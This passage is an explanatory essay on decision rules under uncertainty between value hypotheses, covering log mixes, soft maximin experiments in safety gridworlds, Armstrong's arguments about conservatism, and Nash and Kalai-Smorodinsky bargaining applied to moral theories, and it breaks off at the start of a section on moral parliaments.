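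Some formulas with this name can penalize an improvement. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a paper about what reward functions can express, defines a soft maximum as a weighted average of an option's scores, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. If the weights shrink exponentially instead, the average approximates the minimum, but unlike the log-sum-exp version, it can fall when a score rises. With two equally weighted hypotheses and α = 1, scores of 0 and 2 average about 0.24, while scores of 0 and 5 average about 0.03. An agent using this rule would choose the first option, even though the second is better on one hypothesis and equal on the other.

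### Opposed hypotheses

Suppose two hypotheses are strictly antagonistic, and set the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 on each. If an option gives the first hypothesis x, it gives the second 1 − x. With credences p and q, the log mix maximises

p log x + q log(1 − x).

The slope is p/x − q/(1 − x), which is zero at x = p/(p + q). If these are the agent's only hypotheses, the first gets a share equal to its credence. In Torn Up, with 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, Jane would give deworming 60% of her fortune.

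This is a division, not a mutual gain, because Torn Up has no compromise option. A concave mix can select a point on a straight frontier but can't create an option above it.

Other exponents divide the frontier differently. With credences p and q and exponent r, the ratio of the two shares is (p/q)^(1/(1 − r)). At credences of 60% and 40%, the first hypothesis therefore gets about 69% with an exponent of 0.5, 60% with the log mix, 55% with an exponent of −1 and 50% with the minimum. Only the log mix makes the shares match the credences. Under the log mix, a small error in the credences also changes the shares only slightly. At 50.1% credence the first hypothesis gets 50.1%, whereas the weighted sum would give it everything.

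Each share does some good if the hypotheses value different things, such as deworming and soup kitchens, but the shares undo each other if the hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose Jane couldn't buy malaria nets and had 80% credence in total utilitarianism. The logarithmic mix would have her give 80% of her savings to fertility and 20% to contraception, for utilities of 6 and −6 under the two hypotheses. Giving 60% to fertility and burning the rest would have the same result.

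The number of possible outcomes also matters in a related model of agents made up of smaller agents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents each smaller agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The distributions are combined by a logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric mean. Pooling can benefit every agent for some beliefs if there are three or more possible outcomes, but never if there are only two.

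### Diminishing returns or fairness?

Two very different claims can lead an agent to divide its resources. The first is about value, such as a utility of √x for a share x of the cake. A weighted sum already accounts for these diminishing returns because they are part of the hypothesis, as with Armstrong's robot that kept returning to both squares.

Taking the logarithm of each hypothesis's gain is a choice about how to treat the hypotheses. It adds diminishing returns that are not part of any hypothesis. An agent might do this to be fair to the hypotheses, or out of caution about its own credences. Either reason needs its own argument, because diminishing returns to goods such as cake are not evidence that further gains to a moral theory should count for less.

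Suppose an agent dividing a cake between Ann and Ben has 60% credence that only Ann's share matters and 40% that only Ben's does. If utility is proportional to the share, maximizing the weighted sum gives Ann the whole cake. If utility is the square root of the share, it gives her 69%. The log mix gives her 60% in both cases, because log √x is half of log x and halving both terms doesn't change the best split. Here, only the weighted sum's split depends on how utility increases with cake as well as on the credences.

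These two kinds of concavity also differ when the hypotheses are exact opposites. Diminishing returns within a hypothesis then change nothing, but concavity across the two hypotheses produces a division that neither hypothesis gives any reason to want.

### Coin tosses

The log mix in this section takes the logarithm of a lottery's expected gain on each hypothesis. An agent could instead take logarithms of the gains from each possible outcome and then average the results.

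Suppose James is dividing a budget between poverty and animal welfare, with constant returns, equal credence in each theory, and each theory's zero set at its worst option. Both theories rate an even split as highly as a coin toss for the whole budget, so a log mix of their ratings ranks the two options equally. If James instead takes logarithms outcome by outcome, the coin toss is far worse than the split, because one theory's score is zero whichever way the coin lands.

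Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this indifference as a serious objection to the log mix. The log mix appeals mainly because it can justify splitting a budget even when returns are constant, but a coin toss doesn't satisfy most people who want to split. More broadly, the log mix can favour an act that could turn out extremely good or extremely bad on every theory as readily as one that is safe on every theory.

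They also consider the defence that if many donors each toss a coin, about half the money goes to each cause, so the population as a whole splits its budget. They reply that this raises a separate coordination problem, and that it is better to work out first what a single agent should do. The reply seems right for James, who may have no reason to think anyone else is tossing a coin.

Another of their examples shows that the log mix does protect against unequal expected utilities across theories. There are two equally likely states of the world and two equally credible theories. Act a has utilities of 2 and 1 on the two theories in one state, and 1 and 2 in the other. Act b has utilities of 2 and 1 in both states. Averaged over the states, a is worth 1.5 on each theory, while b is worth 2 on one and 1 on the other. With the zero at (0, 0) and logarithms to base 2, the log mix scores a at about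 0.58 and b at 0.5. A weighted sum ranks the two acts equally. So does taking logarithms within each state before averaging, because both acts give one 2 and one 1 in every state.

Taking logarithms outcome by outcome can also lead the agent to choose an option with a lower expected gain on every hypothesis. Suppose one option gives a certain gain of 4 on each of two hypotheses, and another gives an even chance of (10, 1) or (1, 10). The second option has an expected gain of 5.5 on each hypothesis, but with natural logarithms and equal credences it scores only 1.15, against 1.39 for the safe option.

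The ordinary log mix respects unanimity but violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that likes L at least as much as M should also like a lottery between L and any option N at least as much as the same lottery between M and N. Suppose James is indifferent between giving everything to poverty (A) and everything to animal welfare (B). Since a coin toss between A and A is just A, independence implies that A is at least as good as a coin toss between A and B. But the log mix ranks the coin toss between A and B higher.

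If James tosses the coin and it lands on poverty, he is back to comparing A with a coin toss between A and B. The log mix now favours tossing again, and it will do so after every toss, so he has to stick to his original plan to give any money away.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count violating an axiom of expected utility as an objection in itself, because any rule that differs from the weighted sum must violate one. Harsanyi's theorem shows that an agent that obeys those axioms and always respects unanimity maximises a weighted sum. An agent that does anything else must give up either the axioms or unanimity, and the two versions of the logarithm differ in which they give up.

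### Is there ever a reason to take the minimum?

The minimum is the most cautious member of the family. It is also equivalent to a weighted sum with pessimistic weights, meaning the weights for which the highest sum any policy can reach is as low as possible. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this idea to train systems with several objectives. In Procreation, with gains measured from −10, the highest possible sum is 16 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but only 13 with equal weights. No weights bring it lower, and 13 is also the gain that the nets guarantee on both theories. The calculation doesn't use Jane's credences.

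Armstrong argues that an agent can get the caution it needs without giving up its credences. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he imagines an AI system with a budget of 1,000 to invest in variables that people might care about. They certainly care about 5 variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the system doesn't know which 100. A variable's level is the square root of the amount invested in it, except that some of the uncertain variables are "stiff" and need forty times as much investment to reach the same level.

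If the system maximises the average of the 5 known variables, it invests 200 in each, raises them to about 14 and ignores the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, it invests something in the uncertain ones but leaves the stiff ones close to zero. Armstrong then changes the utility function to the lowest value among the 105. With few stiff variables, the system mostly gambles that none of them matters. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none matters is about 1.4%, so the system behaves almost as if it had to protect all 1,005 variables.

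The system still maximises expected utility. Under each hypothesis about which variables matter, utility is the minimum over those variables, and the system averages these utilities, weighted by credence. Its caution comes from the assumption that losing any one important thing ruins the value of the rest.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong turns this into a general argument against taking a minimum across hypotheses, which he calls a form of conservatism. He argues that anyone who prefers the minimum must have some reason to think it will work better. They can use that reason to improve the utility functions or credences in a weighted sum, which he calls a Bayesian mix. The weighted sum can then also weigh the danger against other benefits.

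He gives two examples of how maximising the minimum goes wrong. In the first, there are a trillion trillion variables and only one is truly necessary, but nobody knows which. An agent maximising the minimum would treat a loss in any of them as a disaster, although almost every such loss would be harmless. In the second, one possibly necessary variable has already fallen below zero, and the agent would sacrifice almost any amount of value elsewhere for a tiny chance of raising it.

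Armstrong admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, since he designed the Bayesian mix carefully and then simply took a minimum over its parts. He also allows that a cruder rule could be safer in practice if people make mistakes when trying to write down all their trade-offs.

A commenter on the post replies with a case in which an opponent chooses which hypothesis is true. A vehicle has to cross a minefield, and whoever laid the mines tried to predict its route. Suppose there are two roads and the opponent can mine only one. A mine on the left road goes off 90% of the time and one on the right 30% of the time. A driver with fixed credences who minimises expected risk will always take the same road, and an opponent who knows this will mine it. A driver who minimises the worst-case risk will instead take the left road with a 25% chance, which makes the risk 22.5% whichever road the opponent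 mines. This is the lowest risk the driver can guarantee.

Armstrong could answer that the driver should have 25% credence that the mine is on the left, since that is the opponent's best strategy. But at that credence the two roads are equally risky, so the weighted sum gives the driver no reason to randomise, and a driver who always takes the right road is predictable again. The minimum gives the driver a reason to randomise that credences alone don't. In the comments on his 2018 post, Armstrong conceded that his approach doesn't really deal with adversaries.

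The reply applies less clearly to value hypotheses. An opponent can move the mines in response to an agent's decision rule, but nobody can change which moral theory is correct. The reply is stronger for an AI system that learns its reward function from people who might gain by misleading it.

### Experiments with soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several concave mixes on small grids using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Their most successful rule, SFELLA, converts the score x on each objective to log(x + 1) if x is positive and to 1 − e^(−x) otherwise, then adds the results. Further gains therefore count for less, and further losses for more. The system applies SFELLA to its estimates of expected future rewards, so the rule resembles the version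 of the log mix that allows coin tosses.

Each grid had a main objective and a safety objective. In Breakable Bottles, the system earned 25 for each of two bottles it delivered and lost 1 for each step. When it carried both, it had a 10% chance at each square of dropping one. The safety objective penalised bottles on the ground. The researchers judged the result by a separate score, hidden from the system, that deducted 50 for each bottle left there. In Unbreakable Bottles, the system could pick dropped bottles up again. In Doors, it could take a shortcut but had to close the doors behind it, and in Sokoban, it had to move a box without pushing it into a corner.

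The researchers compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with an existing rule that puts safety first up to a set threshold. Each system learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100, and they repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during learning, followed by the score afterwards.

| Grid | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.5 / 36.0 | 1.8 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 27.4 |
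| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.0 / 43.6 | 27.1 / 43.6 | 28.8 / 43.7 |
| Doors | 4.4 / 43.0 | 3.9 / 43.0 | −0.5 / 25.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 / 4.4 | 10.8 / 40.0 | −15.0 / −4.0 |

On three of the four grids, SFELLA did better than the threshold rule during learning and ended at about the same level. It failed in Sokoban, but when the researchers multiplied the safety reward there by ten, it scored 10.9 during learning and 40 afterwards, as good as the threshold rule. SFELLA's curve has a fixed shape, so its results depend on the units of its inputs, and Sokoban's original units did not suit it. Smith and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale of each objective in advance, which brings back the problem of the missing exchange rate.

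Another experiment tested whether the smoothness of the curve caused the faster learning. Rounding the scores before applying the curve generally made SFELLA worse. In Breakable Bottles, rounding the main objective to the nearest 100 lowered SFELLA's score during learning from about 6.5 to −40.

The last experiment compared SFELLA with an older rule, MORE, which adds up −e^(−x) for each objective and so caps what any objective can contribute. Both balanced food and water about equally well. The researchers then added a square with gold, which didn't run down while the system was elsewhere. When gold was worth sixteen times as much as food, the system spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold square under SFELLA and 40 under MORE. Under SFELLA, it gave up a little food and water in exchange. Two rules can therefore be equally concave for losses and still respond very differently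 to a large potential gain.

With many objectives, a cautious system can also end up doing nothing, because almost every action is bad for at least one objective. Smith and colleagues propose that the system ask a person for help if the concave rule blocks an action that a plain sum would choose and no other plan is workable.

These were tiny environments with two or three objectives, and later work has moved to language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes ways to combine several reward models, including the weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum and a rule based on the lowest-scoring group of objectives. It warns that the minimum can be too conservative. *GTAlign* (2025) trains assistants with a measure of joint welfare, √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. This is the log mix with equal weights, and the paper chooses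 it partly because joint welfare is zero whenever either side's welfare is zero.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training a single reward model on many people's pooled judgements combines their preferences by a rule that nobody has openly chosen. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the rule explicit by maximizing the lowest utility among groups of people with different preferences. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the conservative approach, training a system to do as well as possible under the worst error in its utility function. Its algorithms provably converge for both concave and non-concave functions, and it tests them on the safety training of language models.

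## What would the hypotheses agree on if they bargained?

The log mix needs a zero point for each hypothesis, and bargaining theory offers a way to choose one. Suppose each value hypothesis has a representative who cares only about that hypothesis's utility, and the representatives must agree on what the agent will do. The natural zero for each hypothesis is the utility its representative gets if they fail to agree. This is the default point, which economists call the disagreement point.

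John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave economists their standard model of bargaining. In the version Roth gives in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977), a problem with two bargainers consists of a set of points on a graph and one marked point. Each point in the set gives the bargainers' utilities under an agreement they could reach, and the marked point gives their utilities under the status quo. The set also includes the expected utilities of every lottery between those agreements. In Procreation, the set is the triangle of Jane's options, but the story doesn't specify a status quo.

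### Nash's axioms

Kaczmarek and colleagues list the four conditions that Nash placed on an agreement:

- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a bargainer's utility function makes no difference to the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: the agreement is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: bargainers in identical positions end up with equal utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to the agreement.

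The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the option with the largest product of gains over the default point. For example, the bargainers prefer gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) to gains of 2 and 6 (product 12).

The proof starts with the option that has the largest product of gains. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which this option gives each bargainer a gain of 1, or (1, 1). No available agreement can have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of it and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but the largest available product is 1. Now suppose we add every imaginable agreement whose gains add up to 2 or less. The enlarged problem is symmetric between the bargainers, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they choose (1, 1). Removing the extra agreements leaves (1, 1) available, so by the fourth axiom they still choose it.

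Roth proved that Pareto optimality can be replaced, without changing the result, by an axiom of individual rationality that requires every bargainer to do better than the default. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) reaches a solution in a second way, by modeling the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts alone. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so the argument for applying the solution to value hypotheses has to rest mostly on the axioms.

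Scale invariance suits value hypotheses because there is no exchange rate between them. Symmetry suits them only if the agent has equal credence in each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore use the asymmetric Nash solution, with the credences as exponents. This is the log mix with value measured from the default point, and it excludes any option worse than the default on either hypothesis.

### Two options and three

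Suppose the agent has two options, the hypotheses disagree about which is better, and the default is the worst-case point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash solution is then the random dictator point, where the agent picks each hypothesis's favourite option with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis. The log mix divided a straight frontier in the same way. The product falls steadily as the agent moves away from that point in either direction.

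A third option can make the lottery unnecessary. In their example, the two hypotheses' favourite options have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third option has (0.7, 0.7), and the default has (0, 0). The bargaining solution chooses the third option with certainty if the credence in the first hypothesis is between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving from the third option towards the first hypothesis's favourite adds 0.3 to the first hypothesis's gain for every 0.7 it takes from the second's. As fractions of the 0.7 that each already has, the increase is 3/7 and the loss is 1. Weighted by credences of 0.7 and 0.3, both equal 0.3, so the solution starts to move towards the first hypothesis's favourite once the credence in that hypothesis exceeds 0.7.

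On these scales, the weighted sum picks the third option over the same range of credences as the Nash solution does, but the two rules differ outside that range. At 80% credence in the first hypothesis, the weighted sum selects (1, 0), while the Nash solution is a lottery worth about (0.8, 0.47). The random dictator point is (0.8, 0.2), so bargaining gives the first hypothesis the same value as random dictatorship and the second more than twice as much.

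### Choosing a default

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what happens if they don't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no such fact for moral theories and suggest picking whichever default gives sensible results. They mention the worst-case point, the random dictator point and an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose another default, in which each hypothesis's representative spends a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis.

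The choice makes a large difference to Jane in Procreation. In the table, she has 80% credence in total utilitarianism and 20% in anti-natalism. Each pair of numbers gives the utility on total utilitarianism first. The rest of her savings go to fertility.

| Default | Utilities at the default | Exponents | Share for nets | Utilities of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case point | (−10, −10) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 57% | (6, −2.6) |
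| Doing nothing | (0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 90% | (3.7, 1.7) |
| Random dictator point | (6, −6) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 36% | (7.5, −5.3) |
| Proportional shares | (6, −6) | Equal | 44% | (6.9, −4.3) |

Adding an option that nobody wants can move the worst-case point. Abdullah, the grantmaker who is unsure whether animals count, faces this problem under bargaining too. Without the migraine proposal, his worst-case point is (10, 0), and with equal credences the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, with gains of 5 and 9. The migraine proposal moves the worst-case point to (−50, 0). Cash then wins, because its product of gains is 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication's is 65 × 9 = 585. This doesn't violate Nash's fourth axiom, which assumes that the default stays fixed. As with normalisation, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to consider only the Pareto frontier, this time when finding the worst case.

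Doing nothing is a simple default, but it gives a veto to any hypothesis that favours inaction. Suppose Sophie could kill one person to save ten. The theory that forbids the killing ranks the default highest, so any agreement that includes a chance of the killing is worse by that theory. Sophie must then refrain even if she has 99.9% credence in utilitarianism.

The random dictator point already reflects the agent's credences. Using them again as exponents counts them twice, which is why Jane gives less to the nets in the third row than in the fourth.

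Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, objects that both the worst-case and the random dictator points penalise risk-averse hypotheses. He describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. Giving a share h of the money to health has a utility of √h on the health theory and 1 − h on the climate theory. On the health theory, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth 0.6, the same as a certain 36% of it, since √0.36 = 0.6. The health theory's representative would therefore settle for little more than 36% to avoid the lottery. Bargaining from the random dictator point gives health about half the money, and bargaining from the worst-case point gives it only 43%. If each representative instead starts with a share of the money equal to the credence in its theory, health keeps its 60%.

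Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because of its attitude to risk. His objection is strongest if the square root reflects only caution. If the square root instead means that the first health donations do the most good, then the last donations are less important according to the theory itself, which is some reason to send them elsewhere.

### How a bad default weakens a hypothesis

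In ordinary bargaining, the party with more to lose from failure concedes more. The same happens with value hypotheses, and it can let a very unlikely one decide the outcome. Suppose a flood is about to drown 201 people and a large colony of insects. An agent can rescue either all the people, or 200 of them and the insects. The agent has 99% credence that only people matter and 1% that only insects do. If doing nothing is the default, the Nash solution is to save the insects and let one person drown.

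Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two utility functions, and d₁ and d₂ the utilities at the default point. If A is the first hypothesis's favourite and B the second's, and these are the only options besides the default, the agent chooses B outright when

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))].

The first fraction is the value lost by choosing B over A, divided by B's gain over the default, both measured by the first hypothesis. In the flood it is 1/200. The second fraction is B's gain over the default divided by its gain over A, both measured by the second hypothesis. It is 1 here because the insects drown both at the default and under A. The ratio of credences is 1/99, which is more than 1/200, so the condition holds. With only 51 people, the first fraction would be 1/50, and the agent would instead hold a lottery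 with a 51% chance of saving the insects.

If the default were instead the worst case on the frontier, the 201st person's life would be all that is at stake on the first hypothesis, and the insects would have a 1% chance. It is debatable which result is better. Letting someone die for a hypothesis with 1% credence looks fanatical, although on the first hypothesis it gives up only half a percent of what the rescue achieves. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that a weak bargaining position explains such a result, but that this explanation won't reassure anyone who finds the result fanatical.

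### The Moral Marketplace Theory

Kaczmarek and colleagues model their default on a market. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, the representative of each hypothesis owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or sign contracts with one another, which they do only if both sides gain. Plant (2022) sketched an early version in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Lloyd's working paper develops a closely related theory.

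In Torn Up, the two theories' representatives have nothing to trade, because one wants only deworming and the other only soup kitchens. Each spends its own share, so Jane divides her fortune in proportion to her credences, which is the same split that the log mix gave her.

In Procreation, the representatives need a contract. Suppose each controls half of Jane's savings. If the anti-natalist funds contraception, the total utilitarian gets a utility of 0 from funding fertility and −3.5 from funding nets. If the anti-natalist funds nets, the total utilitarian gets 6.5 from funding fertility and 3 from funding nets. The total utilitarian therefore does better by funding fertility either way, and by the same reasoning the anti-natalist does better by funding contraception. Without a contract, they would spend all the savings on fertility and contraception and each get 0, although each would get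 3 if both funded nets.

That wasted spending is the default, at (0, 0). The Nash solution maximises

(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)².

The first term is largest when all the money goes to nets. The second term is never positive and is zero in that case, so Jane gives everything to the Against Malaria Foundation.

At credences of 80% and 20%, the representatives would spend 80% of Jane's savings on fertility and 20% on contraception without a bargain. This split is worth 6 under total utilitarianism and −6 under anti-natalism. Equal spending on fertility and contraception cancels out, so each representative can move 20% of the savings to nets. That leaves 60% for fertility and 40% for nets, which is worth 7.2 and −4.8, a gain of 1.2 under each hypothesis. Moving another percentage point from fertility to nets lowers the value under total utilitarianism by 0.07 and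 raises it under anti-natalism by 0.13. The product of the two gains is highest when nets receive about 44%.

The representatives can agree only because Jane can also fund the nets. If she could fund only fertility and contraception, any change that one representative wanted would make the other worse off, so they would keep to the default. Their spending would then partly cancel out, as it did under the log mix. The market structure guarantees each hypothesis a fair share of the budget, but not that spending it will achieve anything.

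Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents and say the difference from the asymmetric solution is unimportant for their purposes. The difference matters if Jane notices that total utilitarianism has two equally plausible versions. Two of the three representatives then want the same thing, so the product counts the total utilitarian gain twice and the nets' share falls from 44% to 40%. My Favourite Theory also depends on how an agent counts theories, but the problem is milder here because the anti-natalist can always return to the default, which keeps the nets' share above 31% however many versions Jane distinguishes. Using credences as exponents would remove the problem, but credences would then count twice, and Lloyd considers that use of exponents undermotivated.

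Representatives can own resources other than money, such as working hours. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing both a career and where to donate. One of her theories says the world most needs climate researchers, and the other says it most needs donations to global health. The climate theory's representative can use its own money and earnings to buy some of the global health representative's working hours. Kathleen might then spend much of her career on climate research and donate everything she can to global health.

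Contracts can also cover later choices. In another of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend today, on D or E, and will have 100 to spend later, on E or F. Each unit spent on D, E or F is worth 10, 2 or 1, respectively, on the first theory and 1, 2 or 10 on the second. If each theory's representative spends half the money each time on the option its theory prefers, each theory gets 750. If they instead agree to spend all of today's money on D and all of the later money on F, each gets 1,100.

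The agent's credences may change before the second payment. Lloyd argues that the agent should follow the contracts its hypotheses would have made from the beginning if it had always had its present credences and evidence. An agent whose credences haven't changed must therefore keep the second half of the deal. One that has largely given up the second theory owes that theory much less, because Lloyd doesn't want "the dead hand" of past credences to rule the agent.

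### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Nash's fourth axiom is the most disputed. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that bargainers may reasonably ask for more when their best possible outcome improves, even if nobody expects them to get it. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces that axiom and derives a different solution for two bargainers, in which each gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made without pushing the other below the default.

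Abdullah's grants show the difference. If he has equal credence in the two theories and the default is the worst case on the frontier, each theory can gain at most 10. The Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, which gives gains of 5 if animals count and 9 if only humans do. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with a 71% chance of eradicating the disease and a 29% chance of the vegan leaflets, which gives each theory a gain of about 6.4.

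The replacement axiom is monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let one bargainer have more at every level of the other's utility, that bargainer shouldn't end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's three-option example, the solution at equal credences was (0.7, 0.7). Suppose an option worth (1, 0.65) becomes available. The second hypothesis can now get more than before at every level of the first's utility, yet the Nash solution moves to the new option, and the second hypothesis falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.74, 0.74), so both hypotheses benefit.

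Like Nash's solution, this one needs no exchange rate. A different weakness is that removing a hypothesis's favourite option can change the agreement even if the agreement would not have included that option. In its basic form, the solution also ignores credences. For two strictly antagonistic hypotheses with the worst-case point as default, it gives each an even chance, whether the credences are 50% and 50% or 99% and 1%. Proportional shares would correct this by building the credences into the default. On a straight frontier, the solution then agrees with the Moral Marketplace Theory. The possible agreements between Jane's hypotheses lie on a straight line, so it also gives 44% to nets when her credences are 80% and 20%.

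### Threats

So far the bargainers have taken the default as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where they can influence it by making threats. Each bargainer first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These commitments fix the default, and the two then divide the gains from agreeing.

Suppose two hypotheses each have a representative who controls half of a budget of 100, and each unit of money is worth 1 to the hypothesis whose cause it funds and 0 to the other. If the representatives each fund their own cause, they get 50 each. Now suppose the first commits to spending its half, if there is no deal, on something that is worthless by its own standard and does 80 units of harm by the other's. Without a deal, the first would then get 0 and the second would get 50 − 80 = −30. Any division of the budget between the two causes is worth 100 in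 total, so a deal gains 130 over this default. Splitting that gain equally gives the first 65 and the second 35, so the first ends up with 15 more than it had before the threat, without carrying it out.

A threat improves a side's outcome only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself. With 30 units of harm instead of 80, the default would be (0, 20) and the agreement (40, 60), so the threat would leave the side making it worse off. If both sides threaten 80 units of harm, the default is (−80, −80) and the agreement returns to (50, 50).

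Threats of this kind make no difference when two hypotheses are strictly antagonistic. For example, the most damaging thing an anti-natalist can do by total utilitarian standards is fund contraception, which the anti-natalist would do anyway. Threats matter when each hypothesis could otherwise be pursued without undermining the other, as with one that values only art and one that values only animal welfare.

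Threats between people also have a credibility problem, because once a threat has failed, carrying it out would only hurt the person who made it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider this a problem for Nash's one-off game but a much smaller one when the players meet repeatedly. It doesn't arise inside a single agent, because the agent designs the procedure and can make every commitment binding or allow none.

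There is a good case for allowing no threats. An agent's credence in a hypothesis reflects how likely the hypothesis is to be right, which doesn't depend on how much harm its representative could do by another hypothesis's standards. If threats were allowed, the ability to do such harm would give a hypothesis more influence. In the example, the agent would move money away from animal welfare because another hypothesis happened to be indifferent to cruelty.

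A default can hurt someone without being a threat, so excluding threats still leaves some harmful defaults in place. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to a market in which a person who knows embarrassing facts about you may sell you a promise of silence. The gossip in his example wants to talk and would do so even if you could never pay, whereas a blackmailer might be interested in talking only as a way to get money. The same distinction holds in the Moral Marketplace Theory, because each representative's default is to spend its share on what its hypothesis recommends. The default therefore includes the anti-natalist's spending on contraception, but not spending on cruelty just to extract a concession.

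By this standard, the worst-case point over all options is suspect. It assigns each hypothesis the outcome that hypothesis ranks worst among those the agent could bring about, even if no other hypothesis recommends it. Adding the migraine proposal weakened the bargaining position of the theory on which animals count, just as a threat to inject the rats would have.

### Bargaining or the weighted sum?

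The two main advantages of bargaining are that it doesn't require an exchange rate between hypotheses and that it makes it harder for an unlikely hypothesis with enormous stakes to dominate the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. Under a weighted sum, she may have to devote nearly all her time and money to them. Under the Nash solution, multiplying the stakes on the insect hypothesis by a trillion doesn't change the outcome. If returns are constant and the default is the worst-case point or proportional shares, insects get a share of her resources equal to her tiny credence that they are sentient. The flood example shows that this protection depends on the default.

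The same insensitivity is a drawback when the hypotheses do share a scale. Devon is 75% confident that the suffering of fish doesn't count, but the weighted sum favors the tofu curry because the fish curry is worth −90 if it does. If these are the only two options and the worst-case point is the default, bargaining gives him a 75% chance of eating the fish, and that chance would be the same even if the −90 were −9 million.

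Lloyd accepts this consequence because he denies that moral theories ever share a scale. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over animals may seem to give human welfare the same weight. He replies that the humans-only version could just as well be said to give it more weight, since nothing else matters on that version. That reply is hard to accept in Devon's case. Devon is unsure whether fish count, and it would be strange if concluding that they do made his own dinner matter less.

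Another test is whether a method can determine how much an agent should pay for moral information. Lloyd considers an agent with 100 units of money and equal credence in two theories. Each theory's preferred option is worth 10 per unit under that theory and −10 under the other, while a compromise is worth 9 per unit under both. An oracle offers to reveal which theory is true. The compromise is worth 900 in total and the true theory's preferred option is worth 1,000, so by the weighted sum the agent should pay up to 100 in value for the answer. Lloyd gets the same price from bargaining by supposing that each representative is certain of its own theory and so expects the oracle to confirm it. But this agreement has the same flaw as the one between the two duellists who each expected to win, since it rests on opposite predictions, one of which must be wrong.

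The coin-toss objection to the log mix and the problem of small worlds also apply to bargaining, and the Nash solution works only for hypotheses that obey the expected utility axioms. Lloyd's alternative, Position Maximin, avoids this last restriction because it needs only each representative's ranking of the deals that are Pareto optimal and no worse than the default for anyone. Each representative starts by accepting only its favourite deal, and then all of them move down their rankings one deal at a time until some deal is acceptable to everyone. In his example, three representatives rank deals X, Y and Z as XYZ, ZYX and YXZ, and they settle on Y once each has accepted its second choice.

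In the published version of their paper (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether bargaining is better than a weighted sum that normalises the theories' scales. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the hypotheses have a common unit. If they do, as Devon's seem to, an agent that bargains discards information about the stakes. If they don't, the agent has to construct a scale for the weighted sum or choose a default for bargaining.

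## What does a moral parliament decide when its delegates are opposed?

A moral parliament is an imaginary assembly in which each value hypothesis has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He first described it publicly in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), where he calls it "a kind of metaphor".

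Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates could win every vote, but Bostrom expects them to make concessions on the few issues that matter most to the utilitarians. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly.

The post left most of the rules open. In a later comment, Bostrom said that the delegates shouldn't engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had no full definition of blackmail and no rule for setting the agenda. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong thread on making the model precise, quotes this comment. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first detailed account of the model and proposed a specific voting method.

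### Proportional chances voting

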